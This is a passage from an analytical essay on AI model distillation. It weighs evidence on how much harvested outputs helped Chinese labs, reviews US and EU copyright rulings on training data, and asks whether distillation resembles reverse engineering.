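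OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after the initial fine-tuning, the student model trained on exact reasoning traces usually did better than the one trained only on summaries. Both then went through further training, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* identifies as reinforcement learning. After that, the student with exact traces led only when both had the most computing power tested for answering. With less, the student with summaries did better. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may still limit how much cyber skill passes to a student. The results are mixed, though this conclusion seems fair for an attacker with a lot of computing power. The comparison measures only what hidden traces add to ordinary outputs, so it doesn't show how much a student gains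 from ordinary outputs alone.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result. After further reinforcement learning, students taught with data that is easy to get from current APIs had improved their reasoning as much as students taught with full hidden traces. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue that earlier studies tested students too soon, right after distillation, when a real competitor would train them further. Taken with OpenAI's result, this suggests that the teacher mainly gets the student started, since a student with a rough idea of how to approach a problem can improve by practising.

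Some of what a student model gains from distillation may not require a stronger teacher. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) describes a test of this on financial reasoning by the AI company CTGT. A model trained on its own outputs reached the same score as one taught by a more advanced Chinese model. The test covers one narrow subject, and CTGT sells specialised models of this kind.

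### Converting the exchanges into tokens

Raw counts of exchanges don't show whether the harvested text was a lot or a little by the standards of AI training. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post amounted to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That works out at roughly 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Suppose the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter about Alibaba were of similar length. Then

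$$28.8 \text{ million} \times 9{,}375 = 270 \text{ billion}, \qquad 28.8 \text{ million} \times 25{,}000 = 720 \text{ billion}.$$

Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. The table uses roughly the same figure for Alibaba's initial training, which is an assumption. It also includes a more cautious estimate, because many tokens in an exchange may be the customer's prompt, repeated context or answers not worth keeping. The last row is the research group Epoch AI's estimate of all the text DeepSeek used for supervised fine-tuning of R1.

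| Text | Tokens | Share of 45 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| All of the 28.8 million exchanges | 270–720 billion | 0.6–1.6% |
| One tenth of that text | 27–72 billion | 0.06–0.16% |
| R1's fine-tuning set | 6.4 billion | 0.014% |

Even the cautious estimate is 4 to 11 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set, though it is a tiny fraction of the data used in initial training. The R1 set is the better comparison because harvested answers are mostly useful in post-training. At that stage, a small amount of text can greatly change how a model uses what it learned in initial training, as when DeepSeek's 800,000 solutions turned ordinary models into good reasoners.

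A small amount of good text can also greatly reduce the computing power needed for reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in 1,000 tries, so that it needs about 1,000 attempts, on average, to produce one success that training can reward. If studying a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten, it needs about ten. The model still has to do most of its learning by practice, but each success takes a hundredth as much computing power. For a company short of chips, this saving may be more valuable than the text.

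More text doesn't bring proportionally more skill, and the totals hide big differences between companies. CNAS says that even if the February total were divided among the three companies, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". That overstates the gap, because an equal division would give each company 8 to 21 times as much as the R1 set, and the real division was far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens on Lambert's assumption, less than the set it had used for R1. On that count, the best known of the accused companies took enough to have helped with particular skills, but the amount could hardly explain a whole model. The 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July would come to far more, between 113 and 303 billion tokens.

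### How much of the closeness distillation explains

In his July statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that distillation takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch, and so lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. He thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier, but can't help them match or pass it. This fits the experiments on getting a student model started, and a teacher model has to exist before anyone can copy it. But Amodei gave no measurement, and Anthropic is both the main accuser and a competitor of the companies it accuses.

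CNAS takes a similar view and offers indirect evidence. Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and would be foolish to run such large operations if they gained nothing. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that the practice is common. China also has fewer specialist firms that supply expert-written training data, so its developers may be getting such data from American models instead. This evidence makes it likely that distillation helps but gives little indication of how much, since a company would harvest Claude's answers whether that saved three months of work or a year.

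CNAS explains why measuring distillation's contribution directly is impractical. A researcher would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the harvested data and once without, but the original model and both sets of data are unavailable, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because science and programming skills are easier to distil, or perhaps because Chinese companies put their limited resources into the skills that customers pay for.

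Fedasiuk is more doubtful, even though he wants the US government to punish the companies involved. He accepts that distillation helps Chinese laboratories bootstrap reasoning, but attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and describes Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents as homegrown. He concludes that ending the harvesting would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Lambert objects that distillation is not unusual. He writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, that his own institute's Olmo models were distilled from a mix of open and closed ones, and that Elon Musk's xAI has distilled from OpenAI. If developers in both countries do it, distillation alone can't explain why some are so much closer to the frontier than others.

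Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 to reason through reinforcement learning from scratch, with no earlier exposure to reasoning traces. A developer can therefore build a reasoning model without copying another company's traces, though one with far fewer chips than Microsoft might not be able to. Z.ai has attributed the gains in its GLM-5.3 model to post-training. That doesn't settle whether distillation contributed, because post-training includes both a company's own reinforcement learning and any fine-tuning on a rival's answers.

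Some allegedly distilled models have outperformed the model they were said to copy, which simple copying does not easily explain. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, both allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 on a private test. The test had ten scenarios in which a model had to find and exploit a real security flaw, including one that allowed an account takeover at a large American bank. The flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1. Lebovic was disputing a White House memorandum issued a day earlier, on 23 April, which said that models built through covert distillation do not match the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on select benchmarks.

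Ten scenarios is a small sample, and Claude's safeguards may have lowered its score on a hacking test. It is also unclear whether these models learned much from Opus 4.6. Both were available by April, but the exchanges Anthropic attributes to Z.ai date from June and July, and the Alibaba exchanges in its September count date from May to July. Any copying that shaped the models Lebovic tested must have happened earlier. But if they did learn from Opus 4.6, they surpassed it through something else, such as their developers' own reinforcement learning or a second teacher model. If they didn't, their developers reached that level of skill without it.

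The next year or two may show roughly how much distillation has contributed to Chinese open-weight models. If American companies manage to block the accused laboratories from using their models and the Chinese models keep pace anyway, distillation probably explained little of their success. If the Chinese models fall behind, it probably explained more, unless their developers' supply of chips also shrinks.

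## Limits on training data and their effect on open developers

Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on books, without asking the authors, before Chinese companies allegedly harvested the models' answers. Critics often bring this up when AI companies complain about distillation. Writers, publishers and musicians began suing over the copying of their work before most of the distillation accusations, so courts have had more time to consider it. The resulting rules apply to both open and closed developers, but they may be much harder on some open developers.

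### Five kinds of limit

People who want to limit training data may be asking for very different limits. The table shows how each one would affect a developer who wants to train on a particular novel.

| Limit | Effect on the developer | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Can't use the novel until the owner agrees | Owners who want control, payment or both |
| Opt-out | Can use it until the owner objects | Owners who know about the rule and act on it |
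| Payment | Can use it for a fee | Owners who want income |
| Disclosure | Can use it but must report its sources | Owners trying to enforce their rights, and researchers |
| Removal of dangerous material | Can use it unless it is hazardous | The public |

A payment scheme that a songwriter can't refuse does little for her if she wants her lyrics kept out of every model. Removing dangerous material from training data is a safety measure and has almost nothing to do with copyright, since a government report on nerve agents, for example, may be in the public domain. Disclosure rules leave developers free to use the data. One such rule is California's Training Data Transparency Act, which PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) describes as part of the first wave of AI regulation.

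### Fair use and the market for books

To train on a book, a developer has to copy it several times, and US copyright law gives the author the exclusive right to make copies. Developers therefore rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's agreement. The statute gives judges four factors to consider: why someone copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much of it they took, and whether the copying harms the work's market. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) lists 138 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States as of 29 August 2026, but only a few have produced a ruling on fair use.

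In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He compared the model to a reader who studies good writing to write something different, and said it would be unthinkable to charge readers each time they drew on a book they remembered. The plaintiffs also complained that Claude would help other people write competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well has the same effect, and that copyright law isn't concerned with this kind of competition.

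Two days later another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) but rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. One person with a language model, he wrote, can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. He considered three ways in which training might harm the market for a book:

- The model might reproduce the book. Meta's Llama models would not produce more than about 50 words of the plaintiffs' books, even with prompts designed to extract them.
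- The author might lose the fee that the developer would have paid for a licence. Chhabria refused to count this, because every unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so owners would win this factor automatically.
- The model might flood the market with similar books. Chhabria called this "market dilution" and thought it would often be enough for authors to win.

The thirteen authors in *Kadrey* barely mentioned dilution. They had no evidence that Llama could write books that competed with theirs, that readers would buy those books instead, or that training on copyrighted books made Llama much better at writing them. The last point matters because Chhabria compared Llama with a model trained only on other text, which might also produce many competing books. He granted Meta summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but wrote that in most cases training without permission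 would probably be illegal. That remark doesn't bind other judges, but future plaintiffs can use it to decide what evidence to collect.

Music publishers are now trying something similar against Anthropic. At a hearing on 21 October 2026, their lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for lyrics in six months (*Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence in AI*, The Straits Times). Anthropic's lawyer replied that the publishers couldn't identify any specific harm to the market. The requests show that people use Claude to write lyrics, but not that they would otherwise have paid for the publishers' songs. Judge Eumi Lee did not rule that day. *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 4 November a California judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend the complaint.

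### Bought books and pirated books

Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries, including the 196,640 books in a collection called Books3. Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use, because each digital file replaced a copy that Anthropic had paid for and none left the company. He did not excuse the pirated copies, which Anthropic had put in a permanent library and kept even after deciding not to train on them. He therefore treated the library as a separate use that training couldn't justify.

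Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether pirating a book solely for training could be fair use. Alsup doubted that it could. Chhabria thought the download had to be judged by its ultimate purpose. Since Meta had downloaded pirated books to train Llama, which he found to be fair use, he held that the downloading was fair use too. But Meta had used file-sharing software that can upload pieces of a file while downloading it, and the authors are still suing over copies Meta may have passed to others.

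Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated copies for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, before fees. It doesn't cover what Claude writes, Anthropic's future conduct, or books missing from the agreed list. Since Alsup had already ruled that training was fair use, the payment is best understood as compensation for how Anthropic acquired the books. A developer who scans a second-hand paperback is therefore much safer legally than one who downloads the same book from a pirate site, even though both copies give the model the same text.

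### The first appeal, and the cases still open

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training went against the developer. ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for legal research using memos that contractors had based on headnotes from Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law, written by Westlaw's editors. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that ROSS's product served much the same purpose as the headnotes, and that ROSS admitted it wanted to replace Westlaw. ROSS could have used the court opinions, which were free, but using the headnotes was easier.

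The judges distinguished ROSS's tool from models that generate new text, so the decision doesn't establish that training a chatbot is unlawful. However, they treated the loss of a developing market for licensing headnotes to train AI as a harm, which both California judges had refused to do for books.

| Question | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company build? | Claude | Llama | A legal search engine |
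| Was the training fair use? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence presented | No |
| Do lost licence fees count? | No | No | Yes |
| Does competition from the new product count? | Not from new books | Yes, with evidence | Yes |

Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the rulings on fees may be reconcilable if evidence of a licensing market matters only after a court has found that the use is not very transformative. A company training a general chatbot would then face much less legal risk from *Ross* than one building a direct substitute for its source. No appeals court has tested this reading on a generative model.

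OpenAI asked a New York court on 4 September 2026 to rule that pre-training on news articles is fair use. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) found no decision as of 5 November. The US Justice Department has argued in that case that training a language model is transformative. Artists' claims against Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its image models, are due for trial in April 2027. The Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI in July 2026. But Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court rejected OpenAI's argument that it lacked jurisdiction because the servers were outside India.

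### Europe's opt-out and its disclosure duties

The European Union set its main rule in its 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for patterns, unless the owner has reserved that right. Owners of online works must make the reservation in machine-readable form, such as an instruction to web crawlers. Research organisations, libraries and museums can ignore these opt-outs when they mine works for scientific research, but they also need lawful access.

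Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including copyright holders' opt-outs, and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's template, the summary must list the main public datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual works. A novelist may therefore learn that a developer scraped a certain site without learning whether her book was in the data.

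The Act partly exempts open-source providers. If a provider releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or an information pack for companies that build on the model. It still needs the copyright policy and must publish the summary, because the published weights reveal little about the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, get no exemption.

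For a developer that already publishes its data, writing the summary takes little extra work. Honouring opt-outs takes more, because someone has to check millions of sites and remove the text of those whose owners have opted out.

### Why the burden may be heavier for open developers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argues that these lawsuits will help decide whether an open market or an oligopoly shapes AI. The group is partly concerned about cost, but open developers also have problems that a small closed company does not.

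Copyright owners can more easily sue developers who name their training data. Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3 among its sources, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* cited that list in their complaint. When Meta released Llama 2, it described the data only as a mix of publicly available sources. But owners have also sued over closed products such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, whose developers disclose little about their training data. If every developer had to disclose its sources, as in Europe, those who now do so voluntarily would be at less of a disadvantage.

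Even rich companies have trouble licensing training data. Meta discussed spending up to $100 million on books, then found that most publishers didn't hold the rights to license them for training and that no organisation sold such rights collectively. Chhabria dismissed the fear that copyright would stop AI development, reasoning that companies expecting to earn billions or trillions of dollars from their products can pay for the materials. That is a good answer to Meta, but it doesn't help a non-profit such as the Allen Institute for AI, which gives its models away.

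*Bartz* allows a cheaper route, which is to buy printed books and scan them. Anthropic spent "many millions" of dollars on millions of books, or perhaps a few dollars to a few tens of dollars each. But Judge Alsup stressed that the scans stayed inside the company. A developer that publishes only weights could also keep its scans private. The ruling therefore helps open-weight developers far more than fully open ones, which couldn't include the scans in their published training data without distributing other people's books.

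Published weights may contain copies of the training text. Alsup assumed that Claude's underlying models had memorised books almost word for word, but the plaintiffs did not claim that users saw those copies, because Anthropic's filters blocked them. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without filters. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that open weights reveal to measure how much of various books the models had memorised. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely.

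European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a developer who publishes the weights of such a model may be distributing the lyrics to everyone who downloads them.

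Open developers can't undo this once the weights are out. A closed provider that loses a lawsuit can add a filter or withdraw the model. Courts may prefer to award money anyway. Chhabria wrote that a developer who loses on fair use will often just have to pay, and Judge Lee, refusing an early injunction against Anthropic in March 2025, warned that retraining released models "could impose unforeseeable costs", as TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use* reports. But money can also be ruinous for a small developer. US law sets ordinary statutory damages at no less than $750 per infringed work. If every book in Books3 qualified, the minimum would be

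$$196{,}640 \times \$750 \approx \$147 \text{ million}.$$

The law makes some allowance for non-commercial work. Chhabria suggested that non-profit training for purposes such as medical research might be fair even if it diluted the market somewhat. But he treated Meta's use as commercial, even though Llama was free to download, because the company expected to make money from it.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

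Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using only text that anyone may reuse. In June 2025, EleutherAI, the University of Toronto and several partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under licences that allow any use. It includes old books, government documents, research papers and computer code. The researchers used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of similar size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with comparable computing power.

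This shows that a developer can build a useful language model without unlicensed books or news, but not that one can build a frontier model this way. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and two trillion tokens is less than a twentieth of what Thinking Machines used to pre-train Inkling. Openly licensed text also contains few recent novels or newspaper articles, and the people who compile it can't be certain that every licence is genuine, because people sometimes repost work under a licence they had no right to grant.

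Respecting opt-outs leaves developers with much more text than requiring permission does. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a fully open model with up to 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens and removed pages they had already collected from sites that later opted out of AI crawling. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of respecting opt-outs on small models in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. Leaving out sites that had opted out by January 2025 made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. An opt-out rule therefore seems much easier for open developers to work under than a permission rule, at least while most sites don't object.

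Authors can reply that none of this affects what a developer owes them. A gardening writer loses the same sale whether the competing book came from a free model or a paid one, and a free model may produce more competing books. In a brief filed by Pryor Cashman (2026), music trade groups similarly argued that AI songs divert royalties from the works the models learned from. They also said that licensing was already practical, because the music industry licenses large catalogues to technology companies. Those deals are good evidence that large companies can pay for licenses, but weaker evidence that a university could.

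A fee that rose with revenue would ease the burden on small developers and still pay authors when a large company earned money from a free model. It would not help an author who wants to refuse the use of her work in training, however poor or public-spirited the developer is. Only an opt-out or a rule requiring permission would meet her objection.

### Whether open-source AI must include its data

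The same conflict appears in the argument over what "open-source AI" means. In guidance on its definition, the Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four kinds. Developers must share data that they may legally redistribute. They must say where to get public web pages and data that others can obtain, including by paying. They need only give a thorough description of data that nobody may share, such as medical records.

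The main argument for this compromise is that the right to train on a text doesn't include the right to republish it. Under *Bartz*, a company may train on a novel it has bought and scanned, but it would need a separate justification to post the scan online. If the definition required developers to publish all their training data, open-source developers could train only on collections like the Common Pile, while their closed competitors could use everything the law allowed.

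Critics answer that a description of the training data is a poor substitute for the data itself. The definition is meant to let outsiders rebuild a system, but nobody can rebuild a medical model from a description of records they can't see. Outsiders also can't remove a disputed book and retrain the model, or check whether the developer left the book out as promised. The Free Software Foundation holds that a machine-learning system is free only if users have the same freedoms over its training data as over its code. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold personal medical data, but would still not call the resulting system free.

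## Whether learning from a model's outputs is ordinary open-source practice

Many open-model developers think they need no permission to train on the outputs of another company's model, because programmers have always learned from one another's products. The joint letter that Microsoft published on 24 July 2026 took a version of this view. It placed distillation in "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", and contrasted it with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models".

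The signatories did not say whether the exception covers the most disputed case, in which a company buys access to a closed model under its own name and trains a competing model on the answers, although the terms forbid it. The exception covers most distillation of closed models by competitors if "unlawful" includes breaking a contract, but it is narrow if the word means only fraud or hacking. This ambiguity probably helped the letter attract signatures. OpenAI signed it, although in February it had accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports. Interconnects AI, the publication of Nathan Lambert, who thinks the alarm about distillation is overblown, also signed. Dario Amodei didn't, but he wrote in Anthropic's reply that he agreed with handling the problem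 through targeted legal and commercial measures.

The argument behind the letter's phrase has four steps:

1. People have always been free to learn from what a published product visibly does.
2. A model's outputs are visible to anyone who uses it.
3. Training on those outputs is learning of this kind.
4. So developers should be as free to train on a model's outputs as engineers are to reverse-engineer a product.

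Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* gives a sympathetic analogy for distillation, in which a student attends all of a brilliant professor's public lectures, takes careful notes and later builds a shorter course from them. Most people would say the student had learned from the professor and stolen nothing.

### Permission and reverse engineering

The claim that people have always been free to learn from published products mixes two traditions. In open source, developers give permission in advance through a licence, which is why a programmer may copy a routine from an open-source web browser. In reverse engineering, someone studies a product to work out how it functions, usually without asking the maker.

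Training on Kimi K2.5 is ordinary open-source practice because Moonshot gave permission. As Lambert explains in Interconnects, Claude's and GPT's terms of service generally forbid using their answers to train a competitor, so doing that does not count as ordinary practice. *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia, points out the odd result that Thinking Machines could legally learn from a Chinese model but had no equivalent way to learn from the leading American ones.

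Some small developers respect this distinction. The team behind Agaram, a Tamil language model, used Claude, GPT and Gemini to plan work, write code and write the user's side of training conversations, but according to *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), only open-weight models wrote the replies that Agaram learned from. Other non-commercial developers withhold permission to distil their own models. Researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam forbid anyone to distil SHARE, their model for the humanities and social sciences. *SHARE* (2026) explains that they could not ask every author for consent, and that without this rule a company could evade their ban on commercial use by collecting the model's outputs. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, contributors to the Open Source Initiative's forum debated whether a licence can impose conditions on distilled models and still count as open source.

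Common practice has been looser than the providers' terms. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained on text from GPT models. Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups with modest resources have distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Even if providers have rarely enforced their terms, as Lambert also thinks, that doesn't mean they agreed to the breaches.

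If a provider doesn't permit others to learn from its model's outputs, the argument that doing so is ordinary open-source practice has to rely on reverse engineering. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002) write in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* that reverse engineering has always been a lawful way to learn a trade secret in the United States, provided the engineer obtained the product by fair and honest means, such as buying it on the open market. For example, a carmaker may buy a rival's car, take it apart and copy a hinge that no patent covers.

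### Whether anyone can see the outputs

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, doubts that a provider can treat Claude's ordinary answers as secret, because any customer can read them. Fedasiuk replies that access is not really public, since customers have to log in, pay, stay within usage limits and accept terms. He adds that the valuable secret is the behaviour spread across millions of conversations, not any single answer, and that nobody can collect it without a systematic effort.

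A product isn't private just because people pay for it. Anyone who buys a cinema ticket, for example, may learn from how the director builds suspense. But not everyone can buy commercial access to Claude, because Anthropic does not sell it in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

The premise is also false for hidden reasoning traces, because someone who tricks a model into writing out its hidden reasoning is no longer learning from what the product visibly does. Lambert, who otherwise defends distillation, says that nobody should be able to get information through an API that the developer didn't intend to reveal. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full private reasoning, but OpenAI has since reported a large campaign that tried to obtain it.

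### How much work the copier does

The best-known example of reverse engineering in computing is the copying of the IBM PC's BIOS, the built-in program that connected the machine's hardware to its other software. In the early 1980s, companies that wanted to make compatible computers used a "clean room" method. One group of engineers studied IBM's program and wrote a description of what it did, and another group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from that description. The new program behaved like IBM's BIOS, but the companies had paid skilled people to write it independently.

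Like a clean-room developer, a distiller copies behaviour without copying the original's internals. But instead of building the student model from a written description of what the teacher model does, the distiller uses an algorithm to train it directly on the teacher's outputs. A researcher who reads a model's algebra solutions and writes her own exercises is closer to clean-room practice, but she isn't distilling.

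A closer precedent comes from statistical software. World Programming, a British company, wanted to sell a program that could run scripts written for SAS, an American statistics package. It acquired twelve copies of a cheap learning edition of SAS, ran the same scripts through both programs, and changed its own code to make the outputs more alike, according to the Fourth Circuit's *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2017). This closely resembles training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, except that programmers made the changes by hand.

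European judges allowed World Programming to study SAS Institute's software and match its outputs, despite a licence that forbade it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *SAS Institute* (2012) cites a European rule that lets lawful users "observe, study or test" how a program functions. In the United States, World Programming had to pay $79 million for breaking the licence and for fraud in obtaining it, not for matching another program's outputs as such. The dispute supports the comparison between distillation and reverse engineering, but suggests that the freedom to reverse-engineer depends heavily on what the buyer agreed to and which jurisdiction's law applies.

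### Cost, delay and volume

Even if distillation is a form of reverse engineering, restricting it may still be justified. Samuelson and Scotchmer defend reverse engineering because it is usually slow, expensive or both, which gives the original maker time to recover its costs. When copying becomes quick and cheap, they think some restriction may be justified. Their example is plug-moulding, in which a boatbuilder makes a mould from a competitor's finished hull and uses it to produce identical hulls. Twelve American states banned plug-moulding in the 1970s and 1980s. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban in 1989, but Congress gave hull designs their own legal protection in 1998.

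Suppose a developer spends $600 million on a model and earns $100 million a month from it, after running costs, until a competitor offers an equivalent model almost free. If the competitor takes ten months, the developer makes $400 million. If it takes three, the developer loses $300 million and may not build the next model. Someone who copies a product can also avoid the original maker's failures. Samuelson and Scotchmer note that, by some counts, only one in five attempts to develop a drug succeeds, and someone copying drugs can work on just the successful ones.

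A distilled model differs from a copied hull, though. Its developer still needs a capable base model and often a lot of reinforcement learning, and customers may stay with the original because they trust it or find switching a nuisance. Samuelson and Scotchmer approve of a 1984 American law that lets chipmakers copy a competitor's circuit to study it, but allows them to reuse what they learn only in a new design of their own. A company that uses some of Claude's answers to get its own reinforcement learning started resembles that chipmaker, while one that fine-tunes a downloaded model on GPT's answers and sells it as a cheap replacement is closer to the boatbuilder. Since nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to the leading Chinese models, it is hard to say which comparison suits Moonshot or Alibaba.

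This economic argument supports only a limited restriction. Samuelson and Scotchmer think a sensible ban on plug-moulding would cover only new designs and last only until designers could recover their costs. The legal scholar Guan proposes something similar for AI. Good-faith reverse engineering of public outputs would be legal, while direct commercial cloning of protected weights would face a levy and a short period of compulsory licensing.

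Learning from a model's outputs doesn't necessarily become wrong when a machine does a lot of it, though some people think a person may learn from a thousand answers but a machine may not learn from 16 million. The volume is good evidence of what the customers were doing. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis, which looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Collecting more outputs can also do more commercial damage. But AI companies would have particular trouble arguing that the scale of machine learning makes it wrong, because they trained their own models on millions of books.

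### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics of the American companies often argue that these companies trained on other people's work without asking and now object when others do the same to them. The writer Westenberg concludes in *The Great AI Double Standard* that if training on people's work is fair use, distillation must be too. Willems (2025) compares the usual defences in *The Fair Use Paradox*. A model trained on novels and a student model trained on another model's answers both turn text into new weights, both rarely repeat that text word for word, and both can be compared to a person who learns by reading. When Anthropic complained in February, Elon Musk mocked it for objecting to the theft of things that, he said, it had stolen from human programmers. Musk later admitted in court that his company, xAI, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

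The charge of hypocrisy is an incomplete defence of distillation. A novelist who thinks Anthropic wronged her by training on her books can consistently think that distilling Claude is also wrong. The companies should apply the same standard to everyone, but accusing them of hypocrisy doesn't establish what that standard should be.

Their best reply is that the two acts differ. Anthropic trained Claude on novels to make something other than a novel, but a competitor who distils Claude usually wants a product that can take Claude's customers. A novel's reader has also made no promise about how she will use its ideas, while an API customer has accepted terms, and the accused Chinese companies allegedly lied to get access. The Agaram team drew a similar distinction in its own work. It holds that a model trained on a dataset isn't a copy of it, but concedes that this doesn't address the terms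 of two text-recognition tools, which limit training on their outputs.

Fedasiuk adds that authors could sue Anthropic in an American court over its pirated books, whereas no court can make Moonshot pay anything. That is a good reason for a government to consider acting where courts can't, but it doesn't show that Moonshot behaved worse than Anthropic.

Critics make a strong case that Claude can also substitute for writers' work, since people may use its stories, song lyrics and news summaries instead of paying a writer. This is the "market dilution" that Judge Chhabria described in *Kadrey*. The argument about promises is also weaker than it looks. A novelist can't make readers of a paperback agree to terms, as a provider can with a login page, but that doesn't make her interests matter less. Sokhansanj argues that AI companies have benefited from open-source software, published research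 and their own users' data, so letting them learn from everyone while stopping others from learning from them would concentrate power.

The strength of that reply depends on what the student model gains. The essay *Distilling the arguments down* asks whether distillation captures the value of the original authors' writing, the cleverness of the model's engineers, or both. A student model that learns to write sonnets from Claude probably owes more to the poets than to Anthropic, but if it learns to plan a long programming task and use tools, more of the credit belongs to Anthropic's post-training. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, so Anthropic has a stronger claim to what they took than it would to an ability to write sonnets.

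The strongest objection is to dishonest access, but it also applies to Anthropic's pirated books. Someone who accepts learning from material but objects to acquiring it dishonestly can approve of training Claude on books that Anthropic bought, while condemning both its pirate library and the false accounts. That seems the fairest way to apply one standard to everybody.

### A student, a start-up and 25,000 false accounts

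It helps to change the case a little at a time to find where the conduct becomes wrong. A student subscribes to a chatbot under her own name, reads a thousand of its answers about statistics, and writes a short course from her notes. Few people would object, even if some of her readers stopped paying for the chatbot.

She then trains a small model on the same thousand answers, which is distillation. She has still done nothing wrong if the provider allows it, as OpenAI did for customers of its distillation service. If she agreed not to build a competing model and now sells one, she has broken that agreement, although the harm is probably tiny.

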